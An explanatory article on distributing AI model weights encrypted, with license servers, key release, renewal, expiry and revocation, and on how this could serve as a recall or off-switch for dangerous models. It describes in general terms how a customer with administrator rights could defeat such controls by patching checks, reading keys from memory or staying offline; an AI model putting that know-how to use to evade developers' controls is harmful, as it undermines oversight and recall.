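# Encrypted model weights with online license checks, reauthorization and expiry

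## What an encrypted, licensed model is and why anyone wants one

An encrypted, licensed model is an AI model that its vendor distributes only in scrambled form and that a user can run only while the vendor permits it. The whole model sits on the user's machine, but the user needs a key to unscramble it. The vendor's online *license server* releases that key for a particular customer and device until a set date. Once that date passes, or if the vendor ends the arrangement early, the server stops authorizing use and the model should stop working. Publishers of films, music and games have long sold their products on such terms under the name digital rights management (DRM). The idea dates back to at least 1983, when a Japanese engineer devised a system that let encrypted software circulate freely while special hardware controlled its decryption and sent payment to the owner.

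AI developers usually supply a model by keeping it on their own servers and answering requests over the internet, or by publishing it for anyone to download. Encrypted licensing is a middle option, meant to let users run the model on their own machines while the vendor keeps the power to stop it.

### Why nobody can recall a download

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation that uses them) can run the model without help from its developer. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 GB, which fits on a cheap portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in about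 19 minutes. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, although producing them costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to the same report.

While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can update the safety filters, cut off a customer, monitor use or shut the system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them once users download the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, and then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million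 downloads a month at the time of the comparison. OpenAI had no comparable way to undo that release.

Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But deletion doesn't remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also can't force a fix onto those copies, because each holder decides whether to install it.

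Some users have good reasons to want the model on their own premises instead of hosted elsewhere. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for downloadable models that still need the owner's permission, gives the example of a hospital that wants to run a diagnostic model on patient data without sending the data to an outside company. It adds that a hosted model can change without its users' consent, whereas a local copy stays the same. Other users want a local copy because their internet is unreliable. Encrypted licensing suits them less well, since a license that needs renewal every 24 hours removes much of that benefit.

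### What encryption covers and what it leaves bare

Encryption turns data into what looks like random noise, and only someone who holds a secret number, the *key*, can practically reverse it. In the simplest scheme for a model file, a single *content key* both encrypts and decrypts the weights. A modern 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so the vendor has to guard 32 bytes instead of 140 GB. Anyone who obtains both the key and the encrypted file has the model, but the encrypted file itself needs no guarding. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes an encrypted format for model files, says that a vendor could post such a file on a public model hub, provided the master key goes only to authorized users.

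A *digital signature* shows whether a message has been altered since the vendor signed it. The vendor computes the signature from the message with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. A license is a signed message that states who may run the model, on what terms and until when. The user can read it, but changing "72 hours" to "72 years" would invalidate the signature. This protection depends on the program checking the license, and a program that never does so will run without one.

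Security engineers distinguish between data stored on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use by a processor. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit but not in use, because a processor can't compute a useful answer from weights encrypted this way. Before the model can run, the machine has to decrypt the file into *plaintext weights*, the readable numbers, and place them in memory, where a person with enough control of the machine can copy them.

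Homomorphic encryption can compute on encrypted numbers directly, but it is too slow to be practical for a chatbot. Zhu and colleagues report that one fully encrypted pass through a model of about 100 million parameters takes several minutes. A chatbot needs roughly one pass for each word or part of a word it writes, and the 70-billion-parameter model is 700 times larger.

### The customer as the adversary

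Textbook cryptography usually involves two parties who trust each other and an eavesdropper between them. For example, a bank and its customer both want to keep the customer's password secret. Encrypted licensing is stranger because the person meant to benefit from the key is also the person the scheme restricts.

That person owns the machine and has administrator rights, so they can inspect, alter or replace any ordinary program on it, including the vendor's. They can also reset the clock, restore the disk from a backup, or unplug the network cable. These assumptions about what an opponent can do make up the *threat model*, and a claim that a lock is secure means little until its designer has stated one.

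A user who disconnects the machine from the network can keep running the model only until the license expires, unless they modify the vendor's software. Suppose a license lasts 72 hours and the software renews it every 24. A *compliant client*, meaning vendor software that runs unmodified and obeys the license, will stop at most 72 hours after its last successful renewal. Administrator rights are the larger problem, because they let the owner modify the client.

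Published designs assume very different attackers. Zhu and colleagues assume an adversary who has the complete encrypted file and any analysis tool, but no key. They trust the server that hands out keys and leave its protection out of scope. This fits a thief who has copied a disk or a stranger who has found the file on a public hub, but not a paying customer whose machine has just received the key. Cheng and colleagues make the harsher assumption that the user sees every weight and every step of the calculation, and they show that a simple license check then gives little protection. If the program verifies a signed permission and then runs an ordinary model, the user can find the verification step and delete it, even if the signature scheme is unbreakable.

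### Who receives the model

How much the threat model matters depends on who the customers are.

A release to the general public is the hardest case, because the vendor does not know or choose its users and has no practical way to pursue most of them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, that ordinary users need no skill to remove an open model's safety training, because a professional team can remove it once and publish the result for everyone. The same applies to an encrypted file, since one person who extracts the plaintext weights can publish them. If one downloader in a million had the skill and the will to do that, there would be three such people every month at 3 million downloads a month.

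A vendor with a few vetted customers has safeguards besides cryptography. It knows who they are, can write contracts and demand inspections, and can refuse to supply the next model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests limiting downloads to credentialed researchers, following medical collections such as UK Biobank, which admit trusted users and hold them to security standards. Tse and colleagues likewise list controlled download for approved users among the options for models too risky for full release. Encryption still helps in this setting, even if a determined customer could defeat it. If a careless customer loses a laptop, whoever finds it gets only encrypted data, and a customer whose project has ended does not keep a working model by default.

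Buyers of a phone or household appliance are an intermediate case. They are numerous and anonymous, like the public, but the manufacturer has chosen the processor, written the operating system and usually withheld administrator rights. The buyer still has the device for years and can take it apart. Under *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for devices that run models locally, the vendor's server sends the decryption key in a form that only one device can open. The device opens it inside a protected area of its chip, called a *trusted execution environment*, which the owner is not supposed to be able to read. If someone copies the encrypted file to another device, that device cannot decrypt it.

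### Protecting property and recalling a danger

Vendors want to be able to disable a licensed model to protect their revenue, while safety researchers want this to prevent misuse, and a scheme can be good enough for the first purpose but fail at the second. Suppose a vendor licenses its 140 GB model to 200 firms and one of them secretly extracts the plaintext weights for its own use. The vendor has lost one customer in 200. Even if the copy leaks further, many firms will go on paying, because they want support and updates and would rather not face a lawsuit. Now suppose that in the tenth month the vendor learns that the model gives serious help to people who want to make a pathogen, and it cancels every license. Firms with no wish to misuse the model lose access, but the extracted copy, which is the one that matters for safety, still works. Its holder may have extracted it months before anyone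 had a reason to recall the model.

Recall also requires more technical support than rental, which can rely on *expiry*, an end date set in the license. Nobody knows in advance when a danger will be discovered, so recall needs *revocation*, the power to end permission early, and a way to notify every machine that permission has ended.

Nearly all existing designs are meant to protect property. Zhu and colleagues built CryptoTensors for companies that have adapted a model on medical, legal or financial data and regard the result as intellectual property or as private. They list industrial precedents with a similar purpose: Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML can both run encrypted models, and the cloud company CoreWeave encrypts model files for fast loading on servers. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* aims to keep licensed weights off unauthorized devices. *Locking Machine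 Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) has much the same goal and ties a model to the particular characteristics of the hardware the vendor has approved for it. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a model that works at full accuracy only for someone who holds a small set of its weights as a key, again to protect intellectual property. It leaves revocation to future work, an omission that makes more sense in a system for keeping out people who have not paid than in a safety mechanism.

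A smaller group of proposals claims both purposes. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, observe that recent schemes for "secure weight release" promise to protect ownership and prevent misuse but offer only informal guarantees. Cheng and colleagues distinguish the two purposes more carefully. They want a model that needs the owner's permission for every query, and they separate "monetizable" from "loyal", which means that the model enforces the owner's policies, including safety rules. They say payment can be enforced with penalties after the fact, whereas safety requires a check before the model produces anything. The version they built, OML 1.0, relies on hidden fingerprints that identify a copy and on financial penalties for cheating, so by their own distinction it suits payment much better than safety.

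One of these safety proposals has a working prototype. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents a joint project with the start-up Mithril Security, in which a "custodian" leases a powerful model to a "borrower" who runs it on their own machines but whom the custodian does not trust with the weights. The custodian wants to keep the weights secret, get reliable figures on how much computing the borrower does, and have an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. The prototype runs inside protected areas of Intel processors. Its developers concede that it was too slow to deploy and that some hardware attacks still had to be addressed. They also imagine the United States leasing advanced models to allies in this way while protecting the models' intellectual property.

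The other safety proposals are suggestions that do not come with a system. Özcan and colleagues mention Deep-Lock, which encrypts a model's parameters, as a possible way to let only authorized users modify an open-weight model, and they call this line of work early-stage. Tse and colleagues describe parameter encryption and key management on the graphics processor (GPU) as conceptually promising but undemonstrated at the scale of frontier models. *What if we enforced AI model safety at the level of GPUs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also proposes enforcing safety in the processor, to reduce the risks of models that circulate without their developers' safeguards. Casper and colleagues are less optimistic about locking a model to particular secure hardware, which they consider as a temporary stage before full release. They conclude that it could help safety in niche applications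 at best, partly because the special hardware would exclude developers with fewer resources.

Legislators now want an off-switch too. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to shut down or slow models that the government deems too dangerous, and would require the firms to build the technical capacity to comply. A firm already has most of that capacity for models on its own servers, but none for plaintext weights on a stranger's disk. Encrypting and licensing the weights would provide it only for users whose machines still enforce the license.

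## How the weights are encrypted and unlocked

Encrypted licensing usually involves two layers of encryption. The vendor encrypts the weights once with a content key, then encrypts that short key separately for each customer. The second step is called *wrapping*, and only one customer or device can open the resulting *wrapped key*. The large encrypted file can then circulate freely, and the license server handles only small messages.

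### The protocol

Wrapping can use public-key encryption, in which each device has two matching keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the device's public key, but only the private key, which stays on the device, can decrypt it. Let W be the plaintext weights, K the content key, C the encrypted file, and Pᵢ and Sᵢ the public and private keys of customer i. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The vendor picks K at random and encrypts the weights: C = Enc(K, W).
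2. The vendor wraps K for each customer: Uᵢ = Wrap(Pᵢ, K).
3. The vendor publishes C on its own site or a public model hub.
4. The customer's software contacts the license server and proves which customer or device it belongs to.
5. The server checks its records. If the customer may run the model, it sends Uᵢ and a signed license.
6. The customer's device recovers the content key, K = Unwrap(Sᵢ, Uᵢ), and then the weights, W = Dec(K, C).
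7. The client loads W into the inference program, the software that runs the model.

Step 1 happens once per version of the model and step 2 once per customer. A vendor with 200 customers therefore stores one 140 GB file and 200 wrapped keys totaling well under a megabyte. Encrypting the file separately for each customer would take 28 terabytes. Outside AI, *SAFE* (Sullivan, 2026), a draft internet standard for encrypted files, also encrypts the contents once for many recipients. It can require several credentials in turn, such as a private key and then a passphrase.

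The drawback is that every customer has the same K. If one of them gets hold of it and posts it online, anyone who has downloaded C can decrypt the model. K is only 32 bytes, so it is easy to share. A vendor can reduce this risk by encrypting each customer's copy under a different key, but then it can no longer publish one file for everyone, and a leak of W would still give everyone the model.

Step 4 varies a lot between schemes. An API key, a long password that a program sends, identifies the customer's account but not the machine or software that will receive the content key. A device key, as in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, ties the release to one machine. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* also ties it to particular software. In this flow, the vendor supplies the encrypted model and an approved software image, which runs in a protected virtual machine. Before the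 key is released, the processor and GPU produce an *attestation*, which is signed evidence about the hardware and software that are running. A verifier compares this evidence with expected values and rejects it if it shows, for example, unknown firmware or a disabled security feature. If the evidence passes, a key service sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.

Better authentication can change who reaches step 7 and on what hardware, but the inference program still needs W, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* confirms.

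Some products encrypt a model without any license server. Unity's *Encrypt a model*, a guide for developers who put AI models in games and other apps, describes how to encrypt a model before distributing the project, so that only someone with the key can read it from disk. This covers steps 1, 6 and 7. If the developer ships the key inside the app, every copy can open the model forever without requesting permission, so nobody can refuse access.

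### CryptoTensors, file by file and key by key

CryptoTensors, which Zhu and colleagues published in December 2025, is a working format for encrypted model weights. It extends Safetensors, a Hugging Face file format that many downloadable models use.

A model stores its weights in *tensors*, which are grids of numbers. Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the CryptoTensors tests, has 32 billion parameters in 707 tensors. A Safetensors file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, dimensions, number format and position in the file, so a program can fetch one tensor without reading the rest. CryptoTensors encrypts only the tensors and leaves the header readable, because encrypting the whole file would prevent this. Each encrypted tensor takes up exactly as much space as the original. An ordinary Safetensors program can still open the file, but the numbers it reads from the tensors are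 meaningless. The drawback is that anyone who downloads the file can see how the model is laid out.

The vendor encrypts each tensor Wⱼ with its own random key Kⱼ and stores the result, Cⱼ = Enc(Kⱼ, Wⱼ), in the file. It then encrypts all the tensor keys with a single *master key* M and stores the results, Enc(M, Kⱼ), in the header. Separate keys let a program decrypt just the tensors it needs, and they make the vendor less likely to reuse a key in a way that weakens the encryption. The vendor can also leave some tensors unencrypted. For example, a company that has adapted a public model might encrypt only the parts it changed.

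M plays the same role as K in the protocol above, since whoever has M can open everything. The wrapping inside the file is therefore per tensor, not per customer, and every authorized customer ends up with the same master key. A vendor can change M without encrypting the model again. The CryptoTensors documentation lists functions for rewrapping a file or just its header, and encryption adds only 178 KB of header data to Qwen3-32B. But anyone who kept the old file and the old master key can still use them.

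The vendor also signs the header, which makes any change to the wrapped keys or access rules detectable. The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches a check value to each encrypted tensor, which exposes any change to the weights. This protects customers as well as the vendor, because a third party can't alter the weights in a file on a public hub undetected.

The file contains two sets of access rules. The loading program on the customer's machine applies the *local policy*, and a *key broker*, the part of a license server that hands out keys, applies the *remote policy*. When a customer opens the file, the program checks the signature and then the local policy, which may require a particular device identifier or an attestation. If both checks pass, the program sends the header and its measurements of the machine to the broker. The broker checks the signature again, applies the remote policy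 and returns M.

A customer who can modify the loading program can make it ignore the local policy, so only the remote policy restrains them. But the remote policy depends on what the customer's machine reports, and a modified program can send a false device identifier. Faking an attestation is harder because it requires defeating the hardware that signs it.

Zhu and colleagues do not claim to stop such a customer, since their threat model covers only attackers without a key. They tested the file format but not a complete licensing system, and left a full demonstration with a remote broker to future work.

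### KoalaVault, a platform built on the format

KoalaVault provides the missing server. Vendors prepare their models with its tool *Koava* (version 0.1.1, released in February 2026), which converts Safetensors files to CryptoTensors and uploads them to the platform. Koava can also upload the encrypted copy to Hugging Face, in a public repository if the vendor wishes.

The customer installs a package that works with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The package logs in to KoalaVault's server with an API key, checks that the software that will run the model has not been altered, and fetches the decryption keys. It holds the keys in memory and never passes them through Python, the programming language people usually use to work with such models. KoalaVault distributes the package only in compiled form and keeps the source code secret, which makes the package harder to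 study and modify.

KoalaVault's integrity check, which it calls attestation, apparently runs as software on the customer's own machine, since the package works on ordinary Windows, Mac and Linux computers and lists no special hardware among its requirements. A customer with administrator rights can tamper with that software, so the check provides much weaker evidence than the hardware-signed attestation in NVIDIA's design. The package keeps the keys away from Python, but it still has to give vLLM the decrypted weights, which are what a dishonest customer would want.

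### What decryption costs

A machine that can decrypt 5 GB per second takes 140 / 5 = 28 seconds to decrypt the 140 GB model. This speed is realistic. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, decrypting a tensor of about 300 MB took 0.055 seconds, or between 5 and 6 GB per second.

The complete loading process was slower, because decryption accounted for only about 14% of the time spent on that tensor. Almost all the rest went on copying the data and converting it for use in Python. Zhu and colleagues also loaded whole models in two common inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, with these results:

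| Program and model | Loading time, unencrypted | Loading time, encrypted | Tokens per second, unencrypted | Tokens per second, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, Qwen3-8B | 4.6 s | 25.6 s | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Transformers, Qwen3-32B | 21.2 s | 107.7 s | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| vLLM, Qwen3-8B | 1.7 s | 27.1 s | 115.9 | 112.9 |
| vLLM, Qwen3-32B | 7.6 s | 111.9 s | 43.1 | 42.9 |

Encryption added 87 seconds to Qwen3-32B's loading time in Transformers and 104 seconds in vLLM. Qwen3-32B is about 66 GB, so if the delay grows in proportion to size, the 140 GB model would take an extra three to four minutes to load. Once loaded, Qwen3-32B ran at practically the same speed as it did unencrypted.

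Some of the delay comes from the first implementation, not encryption itself. That version made several copies of each tensor, so loading a 300 MB tensor briefly used nearly 900 MB of memory. According to its documentation, the current library lets Python use the decrypted data directly, which removes one copy. The CryptoTensors source code also shows a newer version of the format that encrypts tensors in 2 MB chunks, which would divide the 140 GB model into about 67,000 chunks.

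A delay of a few minutes hardly matters to someone who loads a model once and runs it for days. The delay is this short only because the program decrypts the weights once and then keeps them in readable form. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* explains that a language model has to read its weights from memory again for every token it produces. If the program kept the weights encrypted in memory and decrypted them for each token at 5 GB per second, each token would take at least 28 seconds and a 400-token answer more than three hours. CryptoTensors instead decrypts each tensor the first time a program requests it and keeps the result for later use. The library wipes its copy of a tensor's key from memory when it no longer needs the key, but the decrypted weights have to stay in memory for as long as the model runs.

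### A yes-or-no answer and a released key

A vendor could skip the encryption and have the program ask a server whether the user has a license. Google offers this kind of check for Android apps. The server sends a signed reply about the user's license, but code inside the app determines whether the app will run, as Android Developers' *Adding Client-Side License Verification to Your App* explains. Even if the developer requires fresh approval from the server at each use, code inside the app enforces that rule. Google warns that attackers can modify or remove such code, and it urges developers to verify licenses on a server instead. MITRE's public catalog of software weaknesses describes the same flaw in login systems, where a modified client can skip a check that only the client performs.

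A yes-or-no license check would leave 140 GB of plaintext model weights on the user's disk, with only the client software to block unlicensed loading. The server's "yes" contains no data needed to run the model.

Under key release, the server sends the key K, which the program needs to decrypt the weights. A user can remove every license check from the client, but the altered client will still have only the encrypted weights, C, and K has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. Someone who has never had a license therefore can't decrypt the weights by altering the software.

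An online license check for an encrypted model is still only a yes-or-no check if the decryption key is already on the user's machine when the program contacts the server. To get around it, the user only has to find the key. Intel's Security Add-on for OpenVINO, its toolkit for running AI models, is an earlier system that combines encryption with online licensing. The model's developer writes a license for each user, which can limit the time or the number of runs, and a software vendor hosts the license service. When the user loads the model, a component in a virtual machine on the user's side checks with the service that the license is valid, and the model loads if it is. The strength of such a design depends on whether the service's reply also supplies a secret that the user's machine lacks.

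Key release keeps its advantage only until the first successful unlock. After that, a customer who can read the machine's memory can get both K and W. The server can refuse to send the key again, but refusing doesn't remove either one from the machine. A compliant client erases both when permission ends and needs the server's help to start again, but a modified client can keep them. Under a 72-hour license renewed every 24 hours, the machine needs the key from the server only at hour 0. At hour 24 it already has everything it needs to run the model, so a refused renewal has an effect only if the client acts on it.

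## Check-ins, expiry and revocation

A refused renewal works only if the client acts on it. Even if every client does, the vendor faces a tradeoff, because a client that stops soon after a revocation will also stop soon after the license server breaks down.

### The terms of a time-limited license

A time-limited license identifies the customer, the model and usually the device. It also contains a few numbers that tell the client when to check in and when to stop. A 72-hour license might look like this:

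| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issue time | When permission starts | Monday, 09:00 |
| Duration, L | How long permission lasts without renewal | 72 hours, to Thursday, 09:00 |
| Renewal interval, r | How long the client waits before it requests a new license | 24 hours, to Tuesday, 09:00 |
| Grace period, G | How long the model may keep running after the license lapses | None |
| Limit on runs | How many times the customer may start the model | None |

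The vendor signs all of these fields, so the user can't change them. But the client also needs the current time, which it usually reads from a clock the user controls. A limit on runs has a similar weakness if the client stores the count on the user's disk, where the user may be able to restore an older value. If the server keeps the count instead, the client has to contact it before every run.

On Tuesday at 09:00 the client sends a renewal request containing a nonce, a random number used once, so that it can check that the reply is fresh. Normally the server returns a new license that starts immediately and lasts 72 hours, which moves the expiry to Friday at 09:00. A client that renews every day always has at least 48 hours left on its license.

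If the vendor has revoked permission, the server sends a signed refusal instead. The vendor decides in advance whether the client then stops the model at once or keeps running it until the current license expires on Thursday.

The client may also get no valid reply, for example because the server is down, the customer's internet connection has failed, or the customer has unplugged the cable. The client then keeps the model running and retries every few minutes. If it still has no new license by Thursday at 09:00, the license expires and any grace period begins.

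When permission ends, the client stops answering queries and erases the key and the weights from memory, but the encrypted file can stay on the disk. If the customer pays an overdue bill a week later, the server only has to send the key again.

Revocation therefore usually means refusing the next renewal. A vendor could also send a stop order between renewals, but an offline machine wouldn't receive it.

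### Why faster revocation means less tolerance of outages

Suppose a client last renewed its license at hour 0. Without another renewal it may run until hour L + G. Its next renewal is due at hour r, and the worst time for the server to fail is just before that, when the client has used up almost r hours of its license. The time it has left is

T = L − r + G.

Every client that was renewing normally when the outage began will keep working through an outage shorter than T. Clients that renewed more recently will keep working longer.

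For revocation, the worst case is a client that renewed just before the vendor revoked its permission. If that client then goes offline, or if it is a lenient client that lets its license run out, the model can stay in use for up to

R = L + G.

With L = 72, r = 24 and G = 0, a client is sure to survive an outage of up to 48 hours, and a revoked client may keep running for up to 72 hours. Subtracting the first formula from the second gives R − T = r, so the longest revocation delay is always one renewal interval more than the longest outage a client is sure to survive.

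| Duration L | Renewal interval r | Grace period G | Outage survived, T | Longest use after revocation, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 h | 24 h | 0 | 48 h | 72 h |
| 72 h | 1 h | 0 | 71 h | 72 h |
| 24 h | 1 h | 48 h | 71 h | 72 h |
| 24 h | 24 h | 0 | 0 | 24 h |
| 1 h | 15 min | 0 | 45 min | 1 h |

R cannot be smaller than T, whatever numbers the vendor chooses. If a revoked customer unplugs the network cable, their client has a license that is still valid and gets no reply, just like an honest customer's client during an outage. Any time the vendor allows for outages is therefore also available to the revoked customer.

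The easiest improvement is to renew more often. If the client renews every hour instead of every 24, customers can get through a 71-hour outage instead of a 48-hour one, and R stays the same. A strict client that remains online also detects a revocation within an hour instead of a day. The extra traffic is trivial for 200 firms, but 3 million machines send more than 800 requests per second if they renew hourly, compared with about 35 if they renew daily.

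In these formulas, an hour of grace has the same effect as an extra hour of license. Vendors can treat the two differently, for example by showing warnings during the grace period or by granting it only when the server fails to respond, not when it sends a signed refusal. The second rule makes revocation faster for customers who stay online, but not for those who disconnect on purpose.

T also applies only if the machine was switched on before the outage. A laptop that has been off for four days has no valid license left, so it needs the server as soon as it is switched on. After an outage at the licensing firm wyDay, one software seller reported on wyDay's support forum that most customers went into their grace period without trouble, but a couple who had not used the program for some time were locked out.

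The acceptable delay depends on the purpose of the license. Three extra days of use matter little if the vendor only wants to be paid, but that is a long time if the vendor is recalling a dangerous model. The vendor could issue one-hour licenses from the start, but then a hospital that runs its diagnostic model locally would lose the model whenever the license server was down for an hour.

### What happens to paying customers when the server fails

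License servers do fail, and examples from other kinds of software show the consequences. On July 8, 2026, a licensing failure hit cPanel, a program that web-hosting companies use to manage servers and their customers use to manage websites and email. In the cPanel support thread *Issues with license validation on mutiples servers*, a staff member confirmed that the program checks its license daily and that email authentication depends on the result. He attributed the failure to unanticipated traffic and accepted that it was entirely cPanel's fault.

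Reports differ on what the outage affected and how long it lasted. One host warned, in a notice that the outage tracker IsDown (2026) reproduces, that its servers were refusing email passwords because of the license error, although websites and databases still worked. Another host, Verpex (2026), reported that email was fully operational and only control-panel logins were affected. Atlantic.Net marked the problem resolved 40 minutes after reporting it (*cPanel/WHM License Update Failure*, 2026), but IsDown's *WHM login failures* (2026) lists the incident at Liquid Web, a larger host, as lasting about 14 hours.

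Customers in the support thread complained that one failed check could stop a server they had paid for. That corresponds to a license that lasts only until the next check, so L = r, G = 0 and T = 0. Several asked for a grace period. The staff member did not disagree with one critic's argument but said cPanel would not change the design, and he later called the idea a knee-jerk reaction to something that should never happen again.

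A grace period might not have been enough. One customer found an error message about an "incorrect authority delivering the license" and concluded that a faulty reply from the server had caused the program to discard a valid license. IsDown's summary of the Liquid Web incident contains the same message. If this diagnosis is right, the program treated a server error as a refusal. A safer client would discard a valid license before its expiry only after receiving a refusal with a valid signature, and would handle any other reply as if none had arrived.

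Customers also suspected that cPanel had caused the traffic itself by making servers install security updates within an hour and check their licenses during the update. cPanel didn't confirm this in the thread. The risk is general, though, because thousands of clients renewing at once can overload a server that easily handles the average daily load. One customer suggested random delays to spread out the requests. The same customer remarked that pirated copies generally have the license check removed, so the failure mostly hurt people who had paid.

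Architects had a similar experience on October 29, 2025, when a failure in Microsoft's Azure cloud cut off license checks for the design program Archicad. Its maker, Graphisoft, said the disruption lasted seven and a half hours, from 15:45 to 23:15 UTC. Graphisoft's servers were behind an Azure routing service, and the company had disabled direct access to them for security, so it could not route customers around the failure. On Graphisoft's user forum, one customer wrote that nobody in the office could work, and another complained that competing programs can run offline for some time, even days, while Archicad stops as soon as it loses its connection. Graphisoft promised to look into emergency licenses for future outages.

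A third failure did much less harm, though it lasted longer than Archicad's. In July 2025 a data center lost power and then cooling, and wyDay's license servers were down for about a day. According to wyDay (2025), customers who had already activated their software could keep using it, because the client doesn't need constant contact with the server. New customers couldn't activate, and existing ones couldn't move a license to another machine. The same design would let a customer whose license has been revoked keep using the software for longer by staying offline.

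If a vendor goes out of business and switches off its license server, the outage is permanent. Every compliant client stops within L + G, so under the 72-hour license no customer has a working model by the fourth day. The vendor could prevent this by issuing a final license with no expiry date or by publishing the content key. Either would be fair to a hospital that has paid for the model, but the vendor would permanently lose the power to recall it. If the purpose of the license is safety, either someone else has to take over the server or customers have to accept that the model will stop.

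### Two license systems for AI models

Intel's Security Add-on for OpenVINO checks the license when a customer loads the model. OpenVINO's guide explains that the customer's machine must be online at that moment. Checking at loading works well for limiting the number of runs, because the machine contacts the license service at every start and the service can keep the count itself.

Checking the license only when the model loads suits revocation less well. A machine that loads the model once and stays on for six months may not need the license service again in that time. Unless something else triggers a check, the vendor can't revoke permission until the next restart. Load-time checks also mean that someone who restarts the model every morning needs the service every morning, and an outage at 09:00 can leave them without the model for the day. A renewal interval solves both problems by making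 contact depend on elapsed time instead of how often the customer restarts the model.

Intel has since abandoned the add-on. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, reproduces Intel's notice, from its code repository, that it has stopped developing the project and will no longer maintain it. Intel created the repository on October 28, 2020, last changed it on October 28, 2024, and has archived it. Only 16 people had marked it as a favorite. Software vendors hosted their own license services, so Intel's withdrawal didn't by itself shut any of them down, but it left the vendors responsible for security software that Intel no longer repairs.

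In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside hardware-isolated environments, released a more ambitious design called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). The manifest is a file that identifies a model's weights and sets the conditions for unlocking them. The model's builder and a custodian both sign it, and the custodian runs the server that releases the key. As in NVIDIA's design, the server sends the key only after attestation shows that approved software is running in a protected environment.

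WCM also requires renewal, as Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The software that runs the model must renew its authorization at an interval the parties configure. If the authorization lapses, the software must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Both steps are necessary because wiping the key prevents a restart but doesn't stop a model that has already loaded.

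The protected environment is meant to stop the customer from altering this behavior, so WCM doesn't depend on the customer's good will the way an ordinary client does. But it faces the same tradeoff over the check-in interval. A shorter interval limits how long a disconnected machine can keep serving, but customers who have done nothing wrong will lose service sooner if the key server breaks.

OPAQUE published a test suite with 91 cases, and its own reference code passes all of them. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, lists 32 cases at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. Siddique says the cases cover manifest signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the tracking of models derived from others. In a separate demonstration, he requested a key from approved software and then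 from modified software. The server released a placeholder key to the first and refused the second.

These results show that the reference code makes the right decision on the test inputs, but not that a real machine would keep the weights secret. The tests use made-up certificates instead of ones from chip makers, and they leave out the cryptographic check of evidence from a GPU. The public demonstration runs the key server and the customer's software in one ordinary Python program and loads no model. Siddique calls the 91 tests a self-test, not independent certification.

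He is equally careful about the lapse rule, noting that a Python program can record a change from "authorized" to "lapsed" without erasing anything from the machine's memory. Whoever deploys WCM has to connect the rule to the software that serves the model and supply a suitable source of time. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE has also tried the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on cloud servers with protected AMD and Intel processors. These trials are better evidence than the test suite that the first release of the key works, but they don't establish that a lapsed machine clears its memory.

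### Expiry by destroying the key

In all of these systems the vendor keeps the content key and decides who may have it. An older idea is to destroy the key on a fixed date so that nobody, including the data's owner, can decrypt the data again. *Ephemeral decryptability*, a patent by Radia Perlman (2002), describes a version in which one party creates encryption keys with set expiry times and other people use them to encrypt messages. Perlman, then at Sun Microsystems, developed the idea in *The Ephemerizer* (2005) and applied it to stored files in *File System Design with Assured Delete* (2007).

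She wanted to solve a problem with backups. An organization that makes many copies of its files won't lose them in a fire, but it can't be sure of finding every copy when it wants to delete them. Her solution is to encrypt the files, so that deleting the key makes every copy useless at once.

In her design, an outside service, the *ephemerizer*, publishes a public key for each future date and keeps the matching private key. The file system encrypts all files that expire on a given date with one secret file key. It encrypts the file key with the ephemerizer's public key for that date and stores the result with its backups. To read the files after a restart, the file system sends the encrypted file key to the ephemerizer, disguised so that the ephemerizer can't learn the file key. When the date arrives, the ephemerizer destroys the private key for that date. A service that offers one key per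 day for 30 years needs about 10,000 keys, and any number of organizations can share them.

Perlman's design also lets an organization revoke access to a group of files. The organization can ask the ephemerizer to keep a special key for them and later tell it to delete that key or suspend its use. Her example is a spy ship at risk of capture. The enemy might seize the ship's computers and crew, but the key that unlocks the data is elsewhere, and the ephemerizer can refuse to use it for anyone captured with the ship.

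Her treatment of failures is also relevant to license servers. An ephemerizer makes no backups of its private keys, since a forgotten backup could keep expired data readable. Instead, the file system uses several independent ephemerizers and needs only some of them to respond. If any two of five can unlock the data, it stays readable when three fail, but it doesn't expire until at least four have destroyed their keys. Here too, protection against outages makes it harder to end access.

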